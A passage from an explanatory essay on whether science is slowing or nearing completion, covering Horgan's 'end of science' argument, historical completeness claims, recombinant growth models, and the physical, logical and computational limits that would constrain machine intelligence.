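| Institutions reward safe work | The yield differs between funders within one field, and rises when the rules change |

Faulty citation records may explain why disruptiveness has fallen similarly across fields, a pattern Russell Funk cites in Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023) as evidence that the easy discoveries are not gone. The physics ranking fits well with the view that easy discoveries are running out. UnHerd (2023) describes a life cycle in which scientists first explore a new idea, then learn to use it and make their breakthroughs, and finally work out the details. This cycle uses up individual ideas but not science as a whole. For the same reason, Collison and Nielsen hoped that research would speed up again if more of it moved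 into new fields.

Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, searched 34 million papers published since 1900 for ones that open new territory. They mapped which scientific concepts appear together in papers, then picked out the papers that add a link closing a ring of concepts around an empty middle. One example is Leonard Adleman's 1994 demonstration that DNA molecules can solve a mathematical puzzle. The share of such papers rose until about 1930 and then fell steadily. But it rose and fell in much the same way when they shuffled the concepts at random, so much of the decline may come from the map growing denser.

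Longer training has more direct support as an explanation. Jones found that the age at first patent rose among inventors in companies, government and elsewhere, so a queue for university posts is unlikely to be the whole cause. The need for large grants is unlikely to be the whole cause either, because prize-winning economists, who rarely need them, also made their discoveries later.

Critics reply that new theories often replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. By the fifteenth century, an astronomer needed years to master the loops upon loops that Ptolemy's followers used to describe the planets' motion. After Copernicus and Kepler, a student could skip them. Tools also help, because a biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one.

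Physics was the only field Jones studied in which the ages at doctorate and at great achievement fell in the early twentieth century. They were lowest in the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics was complete, and have risen since. A new theory can evidently shorten training, although the people who create it usually have to master the old one first. But Jones's figures record when people actually start, so they already include any time saved by new theories and tools. Ages still rose over the century, which suggests that such revolutions are too rare to offset the accumulation of knowledge.

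Quantum mechanics gave physicists both less to learn and more to find, so this episode can't separate the effect of longer training from the effect of having fewer discoveries left to make. The same is true of AI research, which the science writer Philip Ball offers as a counter-example to the slowdown now that it has won Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry. It too gives researchers less to learn and more to find.

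Experiments have grown most visibly in particle physics. Ernest Rutherford announced the atomic nucleus in 1911 in a paper with one author, while each of the two papers that announced the Higgs boson in 2012 had roughly a thousand or more. Yet co-authorship has also risen since the 1950s in nearly all the social sciences, where research rarely depends on large equipment. Some of that rise reflects specialisation, and some reflects habits of sharing credit, which a commentary in Physics Today links to the pressure to publish for grants. Experiments may also be growing because easy discoveries are running out. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues in Scientific American that as this happens, research needs more resources, and more of it becomes large, planned and predictable.

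It is clearer how institutions could slow science than how much they do. Kedrick and colleagues find that papers which open gaps get fewer citations than others in their first five years but more over twenty. A committee that judges applicants by recent citations will therefore pass over some of the best work. Such papers also come more often from small, less established teams, which are at a disadvantage in competing for large grants. But grant committees can't explain the falling yield of research on computer chips, because those researchers worked for companies. UnHerd's proposal to give 5% of science funding to researchers free of bureaucracy and academic fashion would be a fair test.

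### Which limits would bind machines

Jones starts from the fact that people can hand over buildings and equipment but not what they know. Everyone begins with almost no knowledge and learns at a limited rate. A trained program, however, can be copied. Training the first copy costs more as the amount to learn grows, but the other copies need no further training and can keep working indefinitely. One system can also cover many specialties, so less would be lost in passing ideas between experts. Long training, short careers and inefficient teamwork are largely human limits, though fast reading doesn't guarantee understanding and much laboratory skill is never written down.

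How much machines would gain by escaping the burden of knowledge depends on how much of β it makes up. If it makes up half of the American economy's β of 3.4, machines free of it would face a β of 1.7. The returns parameter r would then rise from 0.3 to 0.6 (with λ at 1), still below the value of 1 above which self-improvement speeds up. To lift r above 1, the burden would have to make up more than about 70% of β. The 30% that Jones attributes to shorter careers is far too small to make up that share. The loss from narrower expertise could be larger, but his model does not determine its size. Machines would also get a one-time gain from knowing a whole field instead of a slice of it, but that would not stop the later decline.

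Running out of easy discoveries would limit any researcher, human or machine. But the supply depends partly on who is looking, because machines might find discoveries that people missed for lack of an enormous memory or the time for millions of attempts. Once machines had found those too, they would face the harder remainder. Institutions would probably constrain machines only in part, because a program has no career to protect, but the people who pay for its computing time may be as cautious as any grant committee.

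Slow experiments limit machines because faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for results. Suppose a medical project takes ten years, six for study and analysis and four for a trial in which doctors wait to see who falls ill. A machine that did all the thinking in an afternoon would finish in four years, two and a half times as fast. A machine a thousand times more intelligent would save only that afternoon, unless it could run trials side by side or choose them so well that it needed fewer. Mathematics and much of software involve little waiting, so machines could get much further ahead of people there than in medicine or particle physics.

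## The claim that knowledge is nearly complete: arguments and track record

Easy discoveries can run out in one field while remaining plentiful in others, but some writers believe the great discoveries have run out almost everywhere. According to this completion claim, most of the fundamental truths of science are known and only details remain. The claim is stronger than the finding that research productivity has fallen, because discoveries could take more and more research effort without ever running out.

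The molecular biologist Gunther Stent made an early and sweeping version of the claim in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). He thought biologists had three large questions left: how life began, how a fertilised egg becomes an animal, and how a nervous system processes information. He also thought geography and anatomy were bound to end because their subjects are finite. Physics had no obvious boundary, but he expected physicists to run into limits on what they could observe, afford or understand.

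Stent also took rapid progress as a sign that the end was near, which makes sense if a subject is finite. Suppose knowledge of it doubles every 15 years. Once researchers know half of it, one more doubling completes the subject, so progress is fastest just before it stops. Horgan makes a similar argument in *The Final Frontier*, a 2006 article for *Discover*. But knowledge of an endless subject could also double every 15 years, so speed alone doesn't show that an end is coming.

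In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in April 1980, the physicist Stephen Hawking made the best-known claim that physics was nearly complete (reprinted in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays*, Hawking, 1994). He suggested that physicists might have a complete theory of all the forces of nature by the end of the century. His candidate was a version of supergravity, a theory that joins gravity to the other forces. He was cautious, and *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics* (Johnston, 2018) sums up his answer as "maybe".

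Physicists lost confidence in supergravity around 1985, although nobody had shown that it failed. In *Godel and the End of Physics*, Hawking (2002) recalls that they thought the decisive calculation would take a good graduate student 300 years. By 2002 he had changed his mind about the goal of finding a final theory. He argued, partly by analogy with a formal limit on mathematical proof, that it may be impossible to write one down in a finite number of statements.

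### Horgan's argument, premise by premise

Hawking thought that physicists might finish their work by finding the final theory. In *The End of Science* (1996), Horgan argued that they would never be able to confirm one. His argument covers all of what he calls pure science, the attempt to understand the universe for its own sake. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists discover facts about a real world. They didn't invent atoms, galaxies or the double helix, so a correct theory of these things will stay correct.
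2. They have already found the largest facts, namely the Big Bang, quantum mechanics, relativity, natural selection and genetics.
3. What remains is either detail within those theories or a question that nobody can test, such as why there is something rather than nothing.
4. Limits on money, instruments and human intellect will keep the untestable questions untestable.

Horgan concludes that pure science will bring "no more great revelations or revolutions, but only incremental, diminishing returns". Ambitious scientists who can't accept this prospect turn to what he calls ironic science, speculation that may be interesting but that no experiment can confirm. His example in *Is Science a Victim of its own Success* is string theory, which treats particles as vibrating strings so small that an accelerator would have to be 1,000 light years around to probe them directly.

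The weakest premise is that the largest facts are already known, because nobody knows how much science could discover. Horgan compares science to the exploration of the Earth, where mapmakers have drawn every continent and nobody expects to find dinosaurs in a hidden cavern. But geographers knew the size of the globe long before they had mapped it, so they could tell how much was left to map.

Physicists can measure one gap in their knowledge, the range of energies they have not explored, and it is large. In 1980 Hawking estimated that accelerators had reached about 10¹⁰ electronvolts and that gravity should set a final limit at about 10²⁸. The largest accelerator has since reached about 10¹³ electronvolts, which leaves a factor of 10¹⁵ unexplored. That range may contain many new layers of structure or none.

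Existing theories also have known faults. Horgan writes in *End-of-Science Meme Infects Edge Website! Again!* that the physicist Lee Smolin told him in 1997 that science's picture of reality is full of holes and inconsistencies. The clearest case is the conflict between quantum mechanics and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists can't consistently apply both where gravity is extremely strong, so at least one of the discoveries Horgan considers finished is incomplete.

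Other critics point to discoveries made after the book. The blog post *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against “consilience”* (2021) lists dark matter, dark energy and the Higgs boson. Two of these are poor examples, because astronomers had evidence of dark matter decades before 1996 and theorists had predicted the Higgs boson in 1964. Dark energy is a better example, because few astronomers expected the 1998 discovery that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Horgan calls this discovery by far the most exciting advance in physics and cosmology of its decade, but says it led to no theoretical breakthrough.

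Horgan says he would be wrong if neuroscientists found an elegant account of how electrical pulses in the brain become thoughts, or if physicists confirmed that space has extra dimensions. It is hard to see what else would refute him if even dark energy doesn't count as a revelation.

If the human brain limits what people can discover, important truths would remain, and machines with better minds might find them. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as geometry is beyond apes, and that grasping them might take a "post-human intellect". Horgan welcomed this as support for his argument, although it also implies that knowledge might keep growing after people reach their limits.

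Horgan did imagine such a mind at the end of his book, and predicted that it would fail to explain its own existence. He admits in *My Doubts about The End of Science* (Horgan, 2023) that he reached this conclusion during a psychedelic trip in 1981. Even if he is right, a machine that couldn't explain its own existence might still answer many other questions.

Horgan's own confidence has moved in both directions. After studying the mathematics of quantum mechanics, he wrote that physics looked like a house of cards, ripe for revolution, because experts can't agree on what the theory tells us about reality. In *The End of Physics* (Horgan, 2025), he hoped that quantum computers might revive the exchange between theory and experiment. Three months later, in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science* (Horgan, 2026), he decided that his gloomy book "wasn't gloomy enough".

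The reasons Horgan gave in 2026 include results that other researchers can't reproduce, cuts in public funding, large numbers of AI-written papers, and the reported fall in disruptiveness, much of which has disappeared after corrections. These are mostly reasons to worry about how people do science, and they provide little evidence about how much is left to discover. In an interview with the podcast publisher Flux (2026), he added that research on consciousness has gone backwards, from one promising approach to many implausible theories. That fits his view that the problem is unsolvable, but physics also had many bad theories before Newton.

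### Earlier claims and what became of them

The most common reply to Horgan is that physicists thought the same in the 1890s. The table lists five claims that knowledge was nearly complete, how we know about each, and what came afterwards.

| Claim | Evidence that someone made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp von Jolly, 1870s: theoretical physics is close to a finished system | His student Max Planck's recollection in 1924 | Planck's own work on quanta (1900), relativity |
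| Albert Michelson, 1894: most of the grand principles are probably known | Printed address | Quantum theory, relativity |
| Max Born, late 1920s: physics will be over in six months | A story that Hawking told in 1980 | The neutron, nuclear forces, quarks |
| Stent, 1969: three large questions remain in biology | His book | All three remain partly open |
| Hawking, 1980: perhaps a complete theory by 2000 | Printed lecture | No confirmed theory by 2026 |

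As a student, Planck asked von Jolly, who taught physics in Munich, about his prospects. By Planck's account, von Jolly replied that there might be a speck of dust to examine in some corner, but that the system as a whole stood secure. The account may be unreliable, because Planck gave it half a century later, after his own work had proved von Jolly wrong.

The evidence for Michelson is much better. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, an address at the University of Chicago in July 1894, he said it seemed probable that most of the grand underlying principles were firmly established. He opened by warning that it is never safe to say the future holds no marvels greater than those of the past, a caveat that popular retellings often omit. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year. Henri Becquerel found radioactivity in 1896, J. J. Thomson identified the electron in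 1897, and Planck introduced quanta in 1900. In 1905 Einstein published special relativity and argued that light itself comes in quanta.

Michelson also said that future discoveries lie "in the sixth place of decimals". According to Today in Science History, he attributed the remark to an unnamed eminent physicist in 1894, then presented it as his own conclusion in *Light Waves and Their Uses* (1903). There he supported it with discoveries that came from small anomalies, such as one in the weight of nitrogen that led chemists to argon, so he expected precise measurement to turn up new facts. But he also wrote in the book, three years after Planck's paper, that the chance of new discoveries ever replacing the fundamental laws was exceedingly remote.

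The science site OpenMind confirms that Lord Kelvin never said there was nothing new to discover in physics, a remark that many books credit to him and date to 1900. *In Defense of Lord Kelvin, Michelson, and the Physics of Decimals* (2016) identifies it as a paraphrase of Michelson. In April 1900 Kelvin gave a lecture on two "clouds" over the physics of his day. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The other was a conflict over molecules, as Kragh explains in *A Sense of Crisis* (2012). The theory of gases worked only if molecules were rigid and had no internal parts, but the light that gases gave off showed that atoms had a complex structure.

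Probably few physicists shared Michelson's confidence. In *The Completeness of Nineteenth-Century Science* (1972), the historian Lawrence Badash compared the belief to a low-grade infection, real but far from virulent. Kragh agrees that it was hardly the general view. Physicists in the 1890s were arguing about whether atoms exist and whether energy is more basic than matter. According to The Hedgehog Review's *The Cultural Contradictions of Modern Science* (2016), some scientists around 1900 worried instead that theories would keep changing forever and nothing would count as settled knowledge.

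### What the failures prove

If only a minority of physicists thought their subject was complete, we have fewer failed claims of completeness to learn from than the popular story suggests. The claims we remember are also a biased sample. People retell Michelson's remark because later discoveries contradicted it, but they have little reason to repeat a geographer's correct claim that there were no more continents to find.

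Early claims that science is complete would fail even if knowledge did have an end. Suppose someone declares science complete every 25 years from 1875 on, and the last great discovery comes in 1995. The five claims from 1875 to 1975 are wrong, and those of 2000 and 2025 are right. But in 2026 nobody could yet judge the last two, so the record would look the same as if science had no end.

Horgan is therefore right that past errors don't show that science will continue indefinitely. He adds that the last few centuries of rapid discovery may be a historical exception. But the record does weaken one kind of evidence for completion, the feeling among good scientists that the main structure is in place. Michelson had that feeling eleven years before relativity, even though he had helped run the experiment whose result relativity later explained.

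Horgan's own prediction has done better. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory by 2020, and he won. This counts in his favour, since he made the prediction in public and could have lost. But the bet was fairly safe, because a prize would have required experimental evidence as well as a theory, and the committee often takes decades to recognise work. The outcome supports his claim that such theories are hard to test, but leaves open whether a correct one exists and whether anyone will find a way to test it.

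### Fields that people have finished

Some searches have ended or nearly ended. Geographers have mapped Earth's land surface. Anatomists still argue over an occasional ligament or gland, but they will not find another organ the size of the liver. Zoologists have found very few large land mammals since the early twentieth century, and their 1993 description of the saola, an antelope-like animal from Vietnam and Laos, caused a sensation.

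The clearest case of complete knowledge is in mathematics. Finite simple groups are the components of all finite systems of symmetry, much as prime numbers are the components of whole numbers. About a hundred mathematicians filled more than 10,000 journal pages classifying these groups, and in the early 1980s they announced a complete list of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. They closed the last known gap in the proof in 2004. Mathematicians know that nothing is missing from this list because they have proved it, whereas nobody can prove that a list of animals or forces is complete.

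The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman measured how fields approach this state in *Quantifying the ease of scientific discovery* (2011). He studied mammals, asteroids and chemical elements, using size to estimate how easy each was to discover. People tend to discover large mammals and asteroids first. They tend to discover lighter elements first, because the heaviest ones don't last and physicists have to make them. In all three fields, ease of discovery fell roughly exponentially, meaning by a similar percentage in each period.

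Arbesman treats the pace of discovery as the product of effort and ease, so the number of discoveries can keep rising as they get harder to make, if effort grows fast enough. Asteroids are an extreme case. Astronomers found the first one, Ceres, in 1801, and it is more than 900 kilometres across. They now know of more than a million, and most new finds are no more than a few kilometres wide. The count of known asteroids has risen at an accelerating rate, even though there seems to be no other asteroid as large as Ceres left to find in the same region.

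This method works only for a known type of object. Arbesman's curves show how one search runs out of discoveries, but not how many other searches remain. Nobody could have predicted from the shrinking size of new asteroids that astronomers would begin finding planets around other stars in the 1990s. Size is also a poor guide to importance, since bacteria and viruses were harder to find than elephants and turned out to matter more to medicine.

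Even a finished list can lead to new discoveries. In 1978 a mathematician noticed that a number tied to the Monster, the largest of the 26 exceptional groups, nearly equalled one from an apparently unrelated part of number theory. Richard Borcherds explained the connection in 1992 and later won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

### The laws behind everyday life

The physicist Sean Carroll makes a more modest claim, most fully in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). He argues that physicists already know all the laws that underlie ordinary experience, which are those for electrons, atomic nuclei, light and weak gravity. He excludes dark matter, the inside of black holes and the first moments of the universe.

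Unlike Horgan, Carroll gives an argument that nothing relevant is missing. According to quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, if an unknown particle could noticeably push on the matter in our bodies, colliding ordinary particles at sufficient energy would also produce it. Physicists have done such experiments for decades, so any particle they have missed must interact too weakly, be too heavy or vanish too quickly to affect daily life. Sensitive measurements of the pull between small weights also rule out unknown long-range forces, unless those forces are weaker than gravity.

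The argument depends on quantum field theory being right at everyday energies, but the theory has so far passed every test there. A deeper theory would have to give nearly the same predictions at those energies, just as relativity nearly matches Newton's laws for a thrown ball. Engineers still use Newton's laws to build bridges. In that limited sense, much of what Michelson called firmly established has survived.

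Yet Carroll's claim leaves most of science open. Hawking said much the same about everyday laws in his 1980 lecture, but pointed out that physicists could solve the relevant equation exactly only for hydrogen, the simplest atom. For anything larger they have to approximate. Nobody has derived human behaviour from the equations that govern the brain's atoms, and nobody is likely to. Some ceramics conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures too high for the standard theory to explain. Physicists know the laws that every electron in these ceramics obeys, but forty years after the discovery they still don't agree on why the resistance disappears.

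Horgan doubts that such problems hide profound new laws. He notes that researchers in chaos and complexity have promised such laws since the 1980s and found none. He may be right, and he would count a theory of those ceramics as detail, but only in the sense that it would not change the most basic laws. The theory could still be very useful for building a power grid.

### Answers that raise new questions

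The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that we will never run out of questions. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), he took up Immanuel Kant's observation that every answer raises new ones. Before anyone knew about chromosomes, nobody could ask how many a person has. A list of today's open questions can't show how close science is to completion, because many future questions depend on concepts nobody has yet.

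This is a good reply to anyone who thinks scientists are working through a fixed list of questions. It doesn't fully answer Horgan, who can agree that questions multiply but add that they get smaller, as when explorers who have mapped a continent go on to ask about every bay and then about every rock in the bay.

Rescher himself thought that progress would slow. He proposed that the number of first-rate discoveries grows with the logarithm of the total effort ever spent on science, so equal advances require exponentially more effort. Suppose each advance of a given size requires total effort to grow tenfold. If yearly effort doubles every 15 years, total effort grows tenfold about every 50 years, and the advances arrive at that steady interval.

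If yearly effort then stops growing, the next advance takes almost 200 years and the one after that nearly 2,000. Rescher's law therefore predicts near-stagnation even though there is always more to discover. Its exact form is uncertain, because he based it on rough historical patterns and on his view that reaching each new layer of nature takes more powerful instruments. But it shows that Horgan could be right that returns are diminishing and still be wrong that the cause is a shortage of things left to discover.

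### More combinations than anyone can test

New ideas can also come from combining old ones, without anyone finding a new law of nature. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the consequences in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred gives a useful new idea, the total rises to about 150, which makes thousands of new pairs possible. If people test all of those and keep repeating the process, the total rises to 212, 324, 624 and then 2,044, and growth soon becomes faster than exponential.

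But in the last of these rounds, people have to test about 142,000 pairs. If they can test only 5,000 in each round, they add 50 ideas every time and end with 350 instead of 2,044. Weitzman concluded that the final limit on growth may be the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, and that the supply of possible ideas may not matter.

The supply grows much larger when more ingredients can be combined. The economist Charles Jones, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, counts possible recipes in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). If each ingredient can be either included or left out, every new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. A machine that tested a billion billion recipes a second for the age of the universe could try every combination of only about 118 ingredients.

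But the untested recipes may not be any good. Jones assumes that productivity depends on the best recipe found so far, and asks how much the best one improves as people try more. In his main case, outstanding recipes are very rare. If recipe scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of a thousand will score about 7.5, the best of a million 14.4 and the best of a billion 21.3. Each thousandfold increase in testing adds the same 6.9 points. The best score therefore grows logarithmically, the same pattern Rescher described, even though people will never run out of recipes.

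Under other distributions, more testing yields larger gains. If a few recipes are enormously better than the rest, the best score can grow with the square root of the number tested, so a thousand times as many tests give a result about 32 times as good. Economists don't know which distribution fits technology better, and it may vary from field to field.

### What completion would mean for machines

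If Horgan is right, no machine will discover anything as fundamental as quantum mechanics, so machines could not surpass us by using physics we don't know. They could still use known physics far better than people do. Kaku made the point with chess, where learning the rules does not finish the game. Chess programs beat the best players without any new rules.

The same has happened within science. Manyika (2026) recounts in *Introductory Notes* that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for protein design and the prediction of protein structure. By 2022 Hassabis and Jumper's company, Google DeepMind, had published predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured. The program that made these predictions learned from the laboratory measurements what folded proteins look like, and it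 relied on no new law of physics.

Horgan warns that knowing physical laws doesn't guarantee that people can put them to use. Physicists worked out the basic rules of nuclear fusion in the 1930s, and by 2006 the United States had spent nearly $20 billion without getting a working power plant. A machine that was better at engineering might have made faster progress, but some of the delay came from the cost and slowness of building large experiments, where it would have less of an advantage.

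Hawking ended his 1980 lecture by suggesting that computers might take over theoretical physics altogether, so the end could be in sight for theoretical physicists even if it wasn't for their subject. This fits the version of the completion claim in which human brains are the limit. If that version is right, a machine might surpass people in basic discoveries as well as in applications.

If nothing fundamental is left for anyone to discover, as the stricter version of the claim holds, a machine's lead would depend mostly on how well it chose what to try. In the example with rare outstanding recipes, testing a thousand times as many combinations adds 6.9 points to the best score. That nearly doubles the score for someone who could test only a thousand combinations, but raises it by less than half for someone who could already test a million. A machine that could reject 999 of every 1,000 combinations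 before testing, without discarding the best ones, would gain the same 6.9 points with no extra laboratories.

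## Limits set by physics, logic and computation

Good judgment about what to try can make up for a shortage of new laws, but some limits apply to every mind, however good its judgment. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit and conclude that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

| Kind of limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Basic physics | Signals faster than light, erasing information without using energy, unlimited computing in a given amount of matter |
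| Real time | Hurrying an experiment that no simulation can replace |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter, and building anything instantly |
| Ignorance and imprecision | Exact prediction or control from incomplete measurements |
| Computational hardness | Quick exact answers to every case of certain problems |
| Logic | Proving every truth, or predicting what every program will do |

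They admit that these limits seldom show whether a machine could do a particular thing, such as stop human ageing. A limit would stop machines from getting far ahead of people only if it were close to what people already do.

### Signals and energy

Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second, and nothing travels faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and thin fibres without an insulating sheath carry them at about 1 metre a second. Signals in copper cables and optical fibres travel at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, more than a million times faster than in any nerve.

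The speed of light limits how large a fast machine can be. Light travels 10 centimetres in one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor, so a bigger machine can't act as a single unit from one tick to the next. But a signal in optical fibre could travel 300 kilometres in the time a nerve signal takes to cross a brain, which is about 1.5 milliseconds at 100 metres a second. In a machine spread around the world, a message would take a tenth of a second to reach the far side. Each processor would complete 300 million ticks in that time, so the parts would have to work largely on their own.

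In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

How close the brain comes to this bound depends on how much it computes. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match it. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. If each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely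 than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%.

The table compares his range with other estimates. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) reports a 1989 estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, and *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher one.

| Estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Merkle, from the energy that nerve signals use | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ |
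| Carlsmith, from neurons and synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, from image-recognition software | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, from software models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Landauer's bound for 20 watts, if each operation erased one bit | 7 × 10²¹ |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because one arithmetic operation can erase many bits. A computer erases information whenever it discards something it can't reconstruct. If it multiplies two 32-bit numbers and keeps only a 32-bit result, it loses at least 32 of the original 64 bits. Real circuits lose more, because they also discard intermediate results. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the loss for N-bit numbers at between N and N log N bits, or 32 to 160 bits for 32-bit numbers. By Carlsmith's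 figures, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do about 10²¹ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, but only 10¹⁹ with today's designs for multiplying circuits. The lower figure is still 10,000 times the number he thinks is probably enough to match a brain.

If a computer keeps enough of its inputs to run a step backwards, that step erases nothing and Landauer's bound doesn't apply to it. In theory, such reversible computers could do any calculation with very few erasures, although Sandberg notes that correcting their errors would still use energy.

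The brain's steps also don't correspond to arithmetic operations. In the full version of his study, published by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes many nerve signals, while a chip does it in one operation.

Estimates of the brain's efficiency therefore depend almost entirely on researchers' assumptions. The 2025 paper concludes that the brain's computing uses 1.26 times the minimum energy, but it assumes that each of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second erases 128 bits. Sandberg cites a simple model of neurons in which each nerve signal erases about one bit. At one signal per neuron per second, the minimum would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, and the brain would use tens of billions of times that. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert says we know so little about how the brain computes that we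 can't even state the problem precisely.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brain efficiency, argues that the brain is close to the energy-efficiency limit for conventional computers. By his account, erasing a bit reliably takes about 50 times Landauer's minimum, and wires waste more energy. The post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that physics requires neither loss, since a machine could recover some of the energy that stores a bit, and moving a bit has no minimum energy. Cannell answers that he meant only the kind of computer people know how to build. Both can be right, since the brain may be hard to beat per joule for a long time even if physics leaves plenty of room for improvement.

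A machine can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, so it could do as much computing as 50 million people even if its hardware were no more efficient than the brain. *Extending Landauer's Bound from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation* (2015) relates the energy reaching an organism, a robot or a whole biosphere to the most computing it could do. The sunlight reaching the Earth could power about a million times as many brains as there are people today.

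Current hardware is far less efficient than physics allows. A switch in a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times Landauer's bound at room temperature. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats such bounds as yardsticks rather than practical targets. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer matching the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, roughly half of humanity's power use, and that closing the gap with the brain would take 120 years. Sandberg replies that this implies about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than almost any published estimate for the brain. Using Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ and a graphics chip that Sandberg describes, the power needed drops to about 40 kilowatts.

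### What logic rules out

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers, provided that a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. Five years later Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that computes a prediction of its own behavior and then does the opposite.

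Both results apply to people too, at least when they reason from fixed axioms. It is harder to say how soon either would limit anyone in practice. Mathematicians study the problem using imaginary computers with only a few internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which five-state machines ever stop when they start with a blank memory. If the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, there is at least one machine with fewer than 750 states for which they can't settle the question. The standard axioms therefore stop being sufficient somewhere between five and 750 states, but few practical questions depend on such cases.

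The physicist Roger Penrose argues that Gödel's theorem gives people an advantage over machines, because a person can see that a certain statement is true even though a machine working from a set of axioms can't prove it. But the statement is true only if the axioms are consistent, and people can't be sure of that for a complicated enough set. A machine that may also assume consistency can prove the statement too. Penrose also suggests that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer could simulate. That would be a real barrier if true, but there is no good evidence for it.

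### Problems that outgrow any computer

A delivery driver who starts in one of 20 towns, visits the others and returns can choose between about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. A computer can find the shortest without trying them all, but in the best-known method with a guaranteed limit on running time, each added town roughly doubles the work. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more towns in the same time. Computer scientists know thousands of problems of this kind, which they call NP-hard.

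This limit is less severe than it sounds, because it concerns exact answers in the worst cases. In 2006 mathematicians found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, because that case had structure they could exploit. Programs that accept a near-perfect route can handle millions of points. Genewein and colleagues stress that adding computing power to a blind search fails even in chess, and that progress comes from better ways of narrowing the search.

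Sometimes, however, even perfect skill would improve only slightly on what people already do. People who sketch a route by eye through a few dozen points usually come within about 10% of the shortest possible length. In those cases, no machine, however intelligent, could shorten the route by more than about a tenth.

Computational hardness is also a conjecture, because nobody has proved that these problems can't be solved quickly. The exponential time hypothesis holds that the work needed to solve one standard problem of this kind must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of this hypothesis, produced with AI systems in 2026. If one of them is correct, some of these problems would be easier than experts thought, though they might still be hard.

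### Weather forecasts and chaos

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of a limit not far above what people can already do with their instruments and computers. The weather is chaotic, which means that two nearly identical starting states drift apart exponentially. In the general formula Sandberg gives, the gap between them grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ is the rate at which they diverge. Forecasters never measure the atmosphere exactly, so their error grows in the same way.

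Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 32 times its original size. The forecast is then good for ten days, or five doublings. Each halving of the error in the starting measurements adds two days, so a 20-day forecast needs measurements 32 times as precise, and a 30-day forecast about 1,000 times as precise. Better reasoning about the same measurements can't supply that precision.

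The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this example, since errors in small eddies and clouds double within hours or less. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated in 1969 that even tiny errors would ruin a forecast of the day's weather after two or three weeks. Forecasts are now useful about ten days ahead, and that range has grown by roughly a day per decade. If Lorenz was right, even the best possible forecaster could predict the weather at most about twice as far ahead as today's forecasters can. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast program beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested, and it made a ten-day forecast in under a minute instead of hours on a supercomputer. Consistent with Lorenz's estimate, it improved the speed of forecasts far more than their range.

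More intelligence could still improve forecasts indirectly, for example through better instruments. The limit that chaos sets on prediction also depends on how fast errors grow. Errors in predicted planetary orbits take millions of years to double, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Genewein and colleagues list living organisms, economies and societies alongside the weather as systems that may be impossible to simulate precisely enough. Nobody knows how fast errors grow in most of them, so it is unclear how much further ahead a superintelligence could predict a war or a market crash.

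### A perfect agent that nobody can build

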